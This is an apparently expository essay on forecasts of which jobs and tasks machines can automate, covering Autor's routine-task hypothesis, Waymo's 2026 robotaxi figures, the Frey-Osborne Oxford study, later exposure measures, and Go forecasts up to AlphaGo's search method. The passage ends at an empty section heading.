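Susskind's other cases vary in strength. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn listed taking orders and waiting on tables among the tasks that resisted automation. Later that year two American restaurant chains announced that they were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. The tablets moved part of the waiter's job to the customer, but they do not take spoken orders or carry plates. In 2015 Autor gave the example of identifying a bird species from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that identifies birds from photographs came out the same year. The app comes closer to doing the task Autor described, though a photograph is easier to work with than a glimpse.

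### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Driving in cities took longer, but machines now do it commercially. By September 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, was offering the public driverless rides in 14 American cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco.

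California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used them to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove 33.3 million miles there between July and September. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives Waymo's total for all its cities up to September 2025 as 127 million miles. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California for the quarter, counting any contact, however minor, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has comparable figures.

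A taxi cannot work in San Francisco without turning left across traffic, so machines can now do what Levy and Murnane found hard to imagine. They still do it with more help and less freedom than an ordinary driver:

- The cars stay inside approved areas. Waymo enlarged these by nearly 250 square miles within a week in October, Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported.
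- Permission comes area by area. A letter from California's utilities commission, CPUC (2026), shows that Waymo had to submit an updated passenger safety plan after the motor vehicle department had already approved a larger area.
- Staff at a distance helped cars 161,824 times in California that quarter, about once every 200 miles.
- Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months before letting them back at the end of July.

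Money is another constraint. Hubbard found that the cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Remote help rises with miles driven, so the empty miles also take up staff time.

Other companies are well behind. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* quotes a state official as saying that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in California, where its rides run under the kind of permit a limousine company holds. Amazon's Zoox sold its first paid rides in August 2026, in Las Vegas. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* describes proposed rules that would require operators to report cars that get stuck and traffic violations noted by the police.

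### Did the line move, or was it the wrong line?

Autor's explanation for such results keeps most of the original theory. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014), he argued that engineers were getting around the paradox with machines that learn from human examples and infer the rules that people follow but cannot state. On this view, the tasks always had rules, and a task becomes routine once a program has extracted them, which moves the line between the two kinds of work.

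His former co-authors, Levy and Murnane, had revised the theory in much the same way in *Dancing with Robots* (2013). They distinguished deductive rules, which a programmer writes as logical steps, from inductive rules, which are statistical equations fitted to past cases. Nobody can write down step by step how a borrower's credit history and savings lead to default, but software can estimate the relationship from data on old mortgages. In the revised theory, a computer could take over a task if it could get the necessary information and process it with either kind of rule.

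They still thought driving would be hard for machines because it requires common sense. Suppose a softball rolls into the street. A laser sensor detects an object three and a half inches wide, too small to be dangerous, while an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after it. The argument resembles Bar-Hillel's about the toy box, since in both cases the machine lacks a fact that people hardly notice they know. But a car that braked for every ball would also avoid hitting the child, even if it had no information about children.

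Susskind built his own explanation on this possibility, arguing that a machine need not follow human rules, whether or not people can state them. The rules people follow are only a small part of the rules that could get a task done, so engineers can learn little about what is feasible from people's inability to explain how they do it. He thought the line between routine and non-routine work had been wrong from the start, rather than having moved, because it sorted tasks by how well people understand their own methods. He proposed asking instead whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone can find a procedure for a machine to do it.

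In a footnote to their 2003 paper, Autor, Levy and Murnane had already called it a fallacy to think that a computer must reproduce everything a human worker does. They pointed out that cash machines had replaced many of a bank teller's functions without verifying signatures or making polite conversation, but they did not apply the point to driving.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov supports Susskind's argument. The machine won by a fast search that no human player could carry out, and nobody had to extract Kasparov's unstated knowledge. Grandmasters did advise its designers, but their advice would not have beaten a champion without that search.

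AlphaGo is some evidence for each side, because it learned partly from records of human games, as Autor's explanation requires, and partly by playing against itself, which could lead it to rules no person had followed.

Autor and Susskind draw different lessons from the same description of the Google car of the early 2010s. Autor wrote that the car steered mainly by comparing what its sensors detected with hand-made maps showing the exact position of every road, signal and sign. He concluded that it was less adaptable than it looked and "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks". Wladawsky-Berger (2014), summarizing Autor's argument, explains that the car handed control to the person inside if the road differed too much from the map. Susskind quotes the train passage as evidence that a machine can drive without driving as people do.

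The maps fit Susskind's explanation, because human drivers do not need them. They also made the task easier, much as a factory does for a robot by always putting the windshield in the same place. Autor and colleagues had cited Herbert Simon's 1960 remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. But a map cannot show where a cyclist will be. Engineers train neural networks to recognise cyclists from labelled examples, the method Autor described. Explaining how driverless cars work therefore takes both accounts, Susskind's for the maps and Autor's for much of the perception. The need for maps has also held the cars back less than the comparison with a train suggests, since Waymo could open an area larger than most cities within a week.

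It is often impossible to say which explanation is right for a learned program, because people usually cannot read the rules out of a neural network and check whether they match the rules a person follows unconsciously. Susskind takes this as a reason for the broader explanation, which allows for either possibility, but it also means that he cannot show that the rules differ. He describes a system that matched dermatologists at spotting skin cancer as searching 129,450 past cases for similarities, and contrasts this with a doctor's much smaller experience. But the system was a neural network that had learned from those cases in training and did not look them up for each patient. Learning from labelled examples is at least as close to Autor's account as to Susskind's.

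### Which version of the hypothesis failed

Susskind distinguishes two readings of the 2003 hypothesis. The weak reading is that machines are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones. The strong reading is that they can do routine tasks but cannot do non-routine tasks at all. Economists have often used both readings in the same paper.

Driverless taxis refute the strong reading, unless its defenders reclassify driving as routine now that a machine can do it. The 2003 paper makes that tempting because it defines the terms in two ways. Its formal definition calls a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit rules, which makes it true by definition that such machines do only routine tasks. Its examples, following Polanyi, instead classify tasks by whether people can explain how they do them. The two definitions agree only if machines have to copy people. They classify chess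 differently, because strong players cannot fully explain how they find a good move, yet a program with explicit rules beat the best of them. Susskind's "routinisable" corrects the mistake about copying people but has a similar weakness, because nobody can apply it to a new task without first finding out whether a machine can do the task.

The weaker claim, that computers replace routine labour more easily than non-routine labour, has held up better. The economists wrote that their model required only this, so their statistical results did not depend on anything stronger. When growth in highly skilled occupations slowed after 2000, Autor still doubted that computers had begun to replace professionals. Business investment in computers and software had fallen by more than a fifth as a share of the economy between 2000 and 2002, and he would have expected it to surge if firms had found well-paid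 work to automate.

But the weak reading describes programs that people write by hand, and it may not apply to programs that learn. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng reversed the older prediction with a rule of thumb. He wrote that AI could probably take over, sooner or later, any mental task that most people do with "less than one second of thought". Recognising a face takes less than a second, and nobody can explain how they do it. As Susskind points out, Ng's rule makes tasks that depend on unstated knowledge the easiest to automate. A likely reason is that people can label thousands of pictures quickly, which gives a learning program plenty of examples. A left turn is harder because it requires many such judgements in a row and ends in an action that could kill someone.

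### Mistaking the current method for the limit

Ng's rule soon looked dated as well. The article that contained it had a table of what AI could do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, observes that the table omitted answering questions, reading comprehension, making images, programming and mathematics. Many of these tasks take a person far longer than a second. Ng had not claimed that AI could do nothing else, but anyone who treated his rule as a limit would have failed to foresee most of AI's progress over the next nine years.

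Erdil thinks that forecasters keep mistaking the limits of the current method for the limits of machines in general. When programmers wrote the rules, economists expected computers to do only tasks that someone could specify, and he finds this view as late as the Oxford study of 2013. Between 2012 and 2019, when programs that learn from labelled examples dominated the field, economists described AI as "prediction machines" and expected cheaper predictions. After programs that write and draw appeared, people began to imagine the future as better chatbots. The 2003 hypothesis fits this pattern, although its qualifier "at present" allowed for the limits to change.

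Erdil illustrates how much the mistake matters with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect and multiplies it by 23%, the assumed share that would be profitable to automate, which gives 4.6% of all work. Saving 15% of the cost of that work makes it about 17.6% more productive, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for better language models, but he objects that it leaves out every task AI cannot yet do, where he expects most of the gains.

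For such tasks he would reason from the human brain. He puts its computing power at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so thirty years of learning, or roughly a billion seconds, takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations. AI companies already have that much computing power, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one could take between 10<sup>30</sup> operations, his upper estimate of what researchers have used so far, and 10<sup>45</sup>, a ceiling on what evolution could have used. He treats each of the fifteen powers of ten in that range as equally likely. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be higher because engineers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

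That result depends more on the range than on anything known about AI. Moravec also reasoned from the computing power of brains, and he expected robot cooks by 2010. Erdil himself considers extrapolation more reliable for tasks that machines can already do to some degree. Driving was such a task by 2010, and a forecaster who followed the cars' progress from then on would have done better than one who asked whether drivers could explain how they drive.

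Susskind has since given up on fixed lines. He now assumes what he calls "task encroachment", in which machines gradually and unpredictably, but relentlessly, take over more of the tasks that people do. Many economists have also dropped fixed lines. Their newer models arrange tasks in a row and let the boundary between people and machines shift with what each can do and what each costs. This avoids the mistake of 2003 but loses most of the hypothesis's predictive power. Someone who believed in task encroachment in 2004 would have expected machines to make the left turn eventually, but could not have said whether they would do it before or after they could write a persuasive legal brief.

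## The Oxford study of 2013: creativity, social skill and dexterity as obstacles

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave a widely quoted estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, were both at Oxford. Google's driverless cars had persuaded them that computers were no longer limited to routine work. They still divided labour into tasks computers could do and tasks they could not, but changed which tasks belonged in each group. With enough data, they argued, a computer could do almost any task that did not require creativity, social skill or dexterity, which they called engineering bottlenecks. They expected machines to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion.

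### The three bottlenecks

One bottleneck was perception and manipulation. Robots could recognise simple shapes, but they had trouble with cluttered rooms and irregular objects, and with detecting and correcting their own mistakes, such as dropping something. Frey and Osborne doubted that engineers would fully solve these problems within a decade or two, but engineers could sometimes avoid them. The warehouse company Kiva Systems had stuck bar codes on the floor so that its robots could always determine their location.

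Another obstacle was creative intelligence. Computers could already produce new work. For example, a program called AARON had made thousands of drawings that galleries exhibited. But it was hard to make computers produce something valuable as well as new. Frey and Osborne thought that to do this, programmers would have to state people's creative values clearly enough to encode them, and people disagree about those values.

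The last was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. Chat programs had repeatedly failed an annual contest in which judges tried to tell them from people. Frey and Osborne attributed these failures largely to the programs' lack of the common sense that people have but cannot easily put into words.

In their arguments about both creativity and social skill, Frey and Osborne assume that somebody has to spell out human values or common sense before a machine can use them. They had just rejected that assumption for driving, on the grounds that machines could learn unstated rules from data.

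### From 70 labels to 47%

The study used O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. Frey and Osborne chose nine of its variables to stand for the bottlenecks:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
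- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

The ratings describe what a job demands of a worker. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges quickly is a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery is a high level.

Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers drew on a workshop at Oxford to label by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They asked whether, given plenty of data, someone could specify a job's tasks well enough for state-of-the-art equipment to do all of them. They labelled the job 1 if yes and 0 if no.

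Waiters and waitresses got a 0. A statistical classifier then compared the job's nine ratings with those of the other labelled jobs. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which assumes that jobs with similar ratings should have similar scores. It measures the similarity of two jobs as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between their ratings and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. Jobs a distance ℓ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and at 3ℓ it is only 0.01, so the closest jobs have by far the most influence. From the labels and similarities the program works out a score f for each job and converts it into a probability:

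P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−f</sup>)

A score (f) of 0 gives a 0.5 probability of automation, roughly what a job unlike any of the labelled ones would get. Waiters got 0.94, an f of about 2.75, even though the experts had labelled them 0, meaning not automatable. Frey and Osborne allowed for such reversals because they treated their labels as noisy measurements that the classifier could correct. But their method doesn't show whether the figure for waiters was a correction or a mistake.

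The last step was to add up the jobs in every occupation that scored above 0.7, which came to 47% of the 138 million jobs covered, or about 65 million. Another 19% were at medium risk and 33% at low risk. Each occupation counted toward the high-risk total either in full or not at all, so delivery drivers and hotel housekeepers, both at 0.69, were left out.

| Step | Where it came from |
|---|---|
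| Choosing and labelling 70 jobs | Expert judgement |
| Choosing nine variables | The authors' judgement |
| Rating each job on the nine variables | O\*NET surveys of workers and job specialists |
| Scoring 702 jobs | Calculation |
| Setting the high-risk line at 0.7 | The authors' judgement |
| Adding up employment to reach 47% | Calculation |
| Expecting this within "perhaps a decade or two" | The authors' judgement |

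Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled jobs and testing it on the rest. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, since the same people had labelled both halves.

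Some of the scores are hard to believe. Barbers got 0.80 and hairdressers 0.11. Software developers got 0.04, although the paper says computers might soon do much of the work of software engineers.

The ratings also give less support to manual dexterity as a bottleneck than the paper's argument suggests. Low-risk jobs had an average persuasion rating of 48, against 32 for high-risk jobs, and the averages for originality were 51 and 32. But low-risk jobs averaged only 22 for manual dexterity, against 36 for high-risk jobs. Averages can hide how the variables work together, and Frey and Osborne said dexterity protected repair jobs in the medium-risk group. Still, the jobs that looked safest in 2013 did so mostly because of their social and creative demands.

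### What other experts said

Because the results depended so much on the labels, Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, gave the same 70 jobs to three larger groups: researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, senior or published roboticists, and a lay group of people who had read an online article about a poker program. Walsh asked them which jobs were at risk in the next two decades, and when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

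| Group | People | Average number of jobs at risk, out of 70 | Median 50% year for most professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 101 | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI researchers | 200 | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Lay readers | 473 | 36.5 | 2039 |

The Oxford group had labelled 37 jobs automatable, and had done so on a stricter question, about equipment that already existed. The larger expert groups were therefore more cautious, even when given twenty more years. The lay readers came close to the Oxford figure, but they were recruited through an article that introduced them to the Oxford study, so their answers do not independently support it.

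The experts also disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation among the AI researchers was 10.8 jobs, so two picked at random would typically differ by about twelve. A small workshop with other members could easily have produced quite different labels.

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 experts how far existing technology could automate individual tasks, instead of whole jobs. The experts gave 4,599 ratings on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today). When combining the ratings, the researchers gave more weight to experts who tended to agree with the others. They then used a Gaussian process to extend the results to 2,067 work activities.

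Physical and manual work had the highest average automatability score, 2.96, and coordinating, managing and advising had the lowest, 2.29. Among individual activities, sewing scored the maximum of 4.00 and teaching online courses scored 1.07. Needing programming was among the features that lowered a score most, which led Duckworth and colleagues to remark that their experts were "relatively safe, or misperceive themselves to be".

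The model's scores for single activities are unreliable. In tests, they came within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time, but giving every activity the average score would have come that close 57.5% of the time. The experts' own ratings are better evidence than the model's extension of them, though they are still opinions rather than demonstrations.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried a smaller panel with more discussion. In July 2022, according to its report *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, it gave 12 computer scientists 13 practical tasks from German and American vocational exams and asked how confident they were that AI could do each one. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. At least seven experts agreed on nine of the tasks, judging that AI could do four and could not do five. They split on the remaining four.

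Much of the disagreement came from how the questions were worded. One task was to make a computer model of a solid object, but the description didn't say whether the object was a cup or a car. Some experts imagined a general-purpose system, and others imagined a machine built for that one job. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because the descriptions left out the details that make work difficult. A second round of questions that September covered separate abilities, such as mobility and language, but the experts found the categories vague and the scale confusing.

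ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later, so the experts' ratings had not taken it into account. In follow-up meetings, they said it had improved on some of the language and reasoning tasks they had considered moderately hard.

### Whole jobs, single tasks and adoption

Critics of the 47% figure objected that machines take over tasks but rarely whole occupations. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half the week advising clients, yet the Oxford method gave both a score of 0.98. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey of adults' skills and work to allow for such differences. They put the share of jobs at risk at 9% across 21 countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *Robots unlikely to replace most human labor, says OECD study*. A later OECD study estimated 14%, with another 32% of jobs at a risk of 50%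 to 70%, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*.

These lower figures come from a different way of analysing jobs, not from a new assessment of what machines can do. The later OECD study even used the Oxford labels. Frey complained to the New Statesman that the OECD had not published a single plot showing that variation within occupations explained the gap between the estimates.

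Frey and Osborne later gave a better reply, using the history of street lighting. Electric lamps made the lamplighter's job so simple that children could do it, and later operators switched the lamps on from substations. Nobody ever built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. An analyst who counted the share of a lamplighter's tasks that a machine could do would have declared the job safe. Counting tasks can therefore underestimate automation when engineers reorganise the work. But the example also weakens the Oxford method, which started from an assessment of whether machines could do each job's existing tasks. Frey and Osborne had tried to allow for simplified tasks, but they could allow only for simplifications they could imagine.

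Another objection is that people may keep doing a job that machines could do, for reasons of cost, law or preference. Frey and Osborne agreed. They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they listed wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors they left out. But they also called most transport, logistics and office workers "likely to be substituted by computer capital", which sounds like a forecast of what employers will do. That wording gave readers some reason to take the 47% figure as a prediction of job losses.

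*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) points out that Frey and Osborne compared their scores with wages and education but not with later unemployment. The 47% therefore remained an estimate of what technology might make possible, with no firm date for checking it.

### What changed with language models

The Oxford study predicted that machines would first take over most transport, office and factory work. Progress would then slow, and jobs that depended on creative and social intelligence would come last. Language models upset this order by learning to write, program and hold conversations while robots still performed poorly in ordinary homes.

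Newer studies replaced the probability of automation with exposure, a rating of how much of a job a technology could do or speed up. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality. Writing and analysis were among the most exposed kinds of work. The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn’t Coming for Everyone’s Job After All* summarised the results as showing that AI could automate some tasks in 80% of jobs and half or more of the tasks in about 20%. "Automate" is too strong, because a writer who produces a draft in half the time is still doing the job. The ratings were again judgements about written task descriptions, and a language model made some of the ratings.

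Records of use avoid that problem but have others. In 2025, Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks and found that software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. The OECD objected that this covers only what people do in a chat window. Chat records leave out physical work such as roofing, and frequent use doesn't prove that the answers were good.

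In February 2026, the International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* reported that older measures gave the highest scores to lower-paid people in repetitive jobs, while newer ones point to analytical, administrative and managerial work. Software developers were rated among the safest workers in 2013 and among the most exposed by 2026.

A measure the OECD published in 2026 only partly fits this reversal. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI with the requirements of each occupation in nine areas, including language, creativity, social interaction and manipulation, and adds up the gaps. Office work has the smallest gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* puts the gap at 2.0 for production work, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services. Lawyers and chief executives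 are among the best protected, as they were in 2013.

The two kinds of measure can both be right because they measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues asked how much of a job a language model could speed up, and lawyers write a great deal. The OECD asked how far AI falls short of everything a job demands, and legal work also demands judgement, social understanding and someone to take responsibility.

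In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne conceded that machines might now do many social tasks that do not require meeting in person, such as telephone sales. They thought that AI could also do creative work that recombines existing ideas. It might write another Batman plot, but not Ingmar Bergman's *The Seventh Seal*. Tests of creative output gave more mixed results. Frey and Osborne kept all three bottlenecks in narrower forms, expecting people to remain ahead in long personal relationships, in radically new ideas and in physical work where mistakes are dangerous.

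They also argued that language models learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing and so "compete with average human talent rather than with superstars". They thought the best possible models might not be much better than those of 2023, because data and money were running short. But they expected their bottlenecks to hold only "in the absence of major breakthroughs". They did not define a major breakthrough, so almost any later success could count as one, which makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute. Frey was still predicting an end to the "era of scaling" in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026).

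### Persuasion, tested directly

Persuasion is a good bottleneck to test because O\*NET defines it simply, as persuading others "to change their minds or behavior". In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which covered both minds and behavior. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

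The result shows that machines can persuade, which refutes the 2013 forecast that they would not soon be able to. It also contradicts the later claim about average talent, at least for this skill, since debate champions are better than average.

An AI system that can persuade people may still be unable to do some jobs with a high persuasion rating. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne give the example of doctors, some of whom are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicine. They suggest that trust built through a personal relationship helps. An AI system that wins an argument or a donation has not shown that it can build such trust over years, and it cannot be with a patient in person.

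The result would not change any score in the Oxford study either, because the nine variables describe only what jobs demand of people. Information about what machines can do enters the classifier only through the 70 labels, so somebody would have to label those jobs again for the scores to reflect the result.

### Manual dexterity in late 2026

Manual work in untidy surroundings has remained much harder for machines. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that, in the OECD's 2026 measure, production work is close to what AI and robots can do, while work with "non-standardised physical activity" is further away. Firefighters, who may enter a different room each time, are among the best-protected workers in the measure. The OECD settled its first set of capability ratings in November 2024 and planned an update for early 2026, so the ratings may not reflect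 what the newest robots can do.

The experts on the OECD's 2022 panel gave several reasons why such work is difficult. Picking objects out of a cluttered space and handling flexible material such as hair were still hard, and working on a human body raised safety concerns. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a robot performs each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the task only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). AI researchers have forecast when machines will be able to fold laundry, which also combines flexible material with many steps.

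Perception has advanced further than manipulation. In 2023 Frey and Osborne expected automation to stay in structured or low-stakes settings for the time being, with driverless vehicles in places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. Waymo's driverless taxis use detailed maps, which fits their point that engineers succeed by simplifying the surroundings, but the taxis drive on city streets, which are less controlled than warehouses and are not low-stakes. A driverless car also has to recognise and avoid the objects around it but not handle them, whereas a kitchen robot has to grip, lift and turn things.

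The Oxford scores look weakest for jobs that depend on this kind of handling. Manicurists scored 0.95 in 2013, supposedly based on equipment that already existed. Nine years later, the OECD's experts were on average only 35% confident that AI or a robot could do a manicure, and 19% confident that it could do a chemical wave, which involves winding a client's hair onto rods. Frey and Osborne were right to list dexterity as an obstacle, but their classifier's score for manicurists barely reflected it.

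## Go: how far off experts thought it was, and what AlphaGo did

Go players take turns placing identical stones on a grid of 19 lines by 19. A stone stays put unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than chess's, but in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a bright beginner could learn to beat the best Go programs within months. Many people concluded that Go required intuition, and that computers would lack it for a long time.

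### Why search was not enough

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that Go would be harder to program than chess because the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious". He thought somebody would have to either state those principles formally or design a program that learned.

The number of possible moves made Go hard for computers. A player has about 250 each turn, and The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) estimated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one by looking 14 moves ahead. Scoring positions was a worse problem. The computer-chess expert Hans Berliner told the newspaper that a single lost pawn usually decides a game between world-class chess players, whereas a Go player can lose a whole battle at the edge of the board and still win elsewhere. Counting territory doesn't help much, because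 one stone can turn a large enclosure over to the other side. Players have to judge which groups of stones are "alive", or impossible to capture. Experts do this by recognising patterns, which programmers found very hard to code.

David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, wrote a program called The Many Faces of Go. It used about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, to narrow the choice to five or ten moves. It was one of the strongest programs of its day but still played badly by human standards. Fotland told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

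Some researchers therefore hoped to learn more from Go than they had from chess. ChessBase's *Forget chess*, a commentary on a 2002 newspaper article, quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis suggesting that Go might be "the fruit fly for studying intuition". But ChessBase's editors thought it far more likely that brute force would win first, as it had in chess.

### Forecasts from four years to a hundred

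| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | 1997 | A hundred years, maybe longer | 2097 or later |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, designer of Deep Blue's chips | 2007 | Within ten years | By 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Four years | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Maybe ten years | About 2024 |
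| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | About a decade, if the trend continued | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, game-AI researcher | 2015 | Five years at most | By 2020 |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Hut, who had made the most pessimistic forecast, later admitted he had been "way off" (The New York Times, *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army*, 2016).

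Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he proposed to beat the best players with the kind of search Deep Blue had used. Better pruning would reduce the moves examined per position to about the fourth root of the number available, or roughly 4 instead of 250. The machine would also store and reuse its results for local battles. Scoring one position properly might still require searching up to a million others, but Hsu expected a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Better chip design, running 480 chips together and ten more years of hardware progress would each contribute a hundredfold gain.

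Yamashita and Bostrom both extrapolated from the programs' past progress and got very different answers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reported in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that Yamashita's 2011 trend line reached the level of the best humans in 2015, only a year too early. Progress then slowed, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put it at about one dan (a grade of advanced player) a year. He calculated that at this rate programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. Redoing Yamashita's calculation in 2014 would probably also have given a later date, and so a less accurate forecast.

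Coulom gave his estimate to a Wired reporter who asked when a program would win without a handicap, and added that he did not like to make predictions. Bowling gave his in answer to a question from Brundage at a conference. Neither seems to have published any reasoning behind his number.

### Random games in place of judgement

By the time Hsu wrote, Go programmers had found a way to avoid scoring positions. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain the method, Monte Carlo tree search, in *Go-bot, go*. From a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. It repeats this many times and counts the wins. If it wins 73% of the random games after move A and 54% of those after move B, A is probably better.

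The program repeatedly picks a promising position, plays a random game from there, updates the win counts of all the positions that led to it and adds one new position to the tree. It also spends some time on moves it has hardly tried, in case one of them is good. When time runs out, it considers how many games it played with each move as well as the percentage it won, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 games (65%) is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10 (70%).

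This worked surprisingly well. In August 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small nine-by-nine board. Crazy Stone, given a four-stone head start, later beat a top professional on the full board, which made it about as good as a very strong amateur. Schaeffer and colleagues expected such programs to match the best players eventually but gave no date.

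### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, kept the tree search but added neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they trained them:

1. They trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, to predict what good human players would do. It learned from 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. On new positions it picked the human player's move 57% of the time, while the best earlier network managed 44%.
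2. They made a copy of this network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After a win, they adjusted it to make the moves it had played more likely, and after a loss, less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. The improved network played itself in 30 million more games. The team took one position from each and trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from that position.

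The team took only one position from each game because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. When it had used whole games, the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

During a match, AlphaGo built its search tree by repeatedly following the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average score of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. Suppose two moves both have a Q of 0.50 and, for simplicity, u equals P / (1 + N). The policy network gave the first move a probability of 0.40, and the search has tried it nine times, so its total, Q + u, is 0.50 + 0.40/10 = 0.54. The second move has a probability of 0.10, but the search has tried it once, so its total is 0.50 + 0.10/2 =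 0.55 and the search tries it next. The policy network therefore influences the search strongly at first and less as results come in.

AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging two numbers. The value network estimated the game's result as v, and a simpler, much faster move predictor played the game out to a result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If v was 0.2 and the quick game ended in a win, the position scored (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. After scoring many positions this way, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. In tests, the version that averaged both numbers won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

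AlphaGo's search worked better when it used the network that imitated people to propose moves than when it used the stronger network that had learned by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of good moves. Self-play helped mainly by producing the games used to train the value network.

Against Fan Hui, the European champion, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu had planned to examine a million times more than Deep Blue, so he overestimated the amount of search needed by a factor of more than a billion. Dreyfus was also wrong to think that digital computers could not do what he called "zeroing in". AlphaGo's policy network does this by picking out a few promising moves before any calculation begins.

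### The matches

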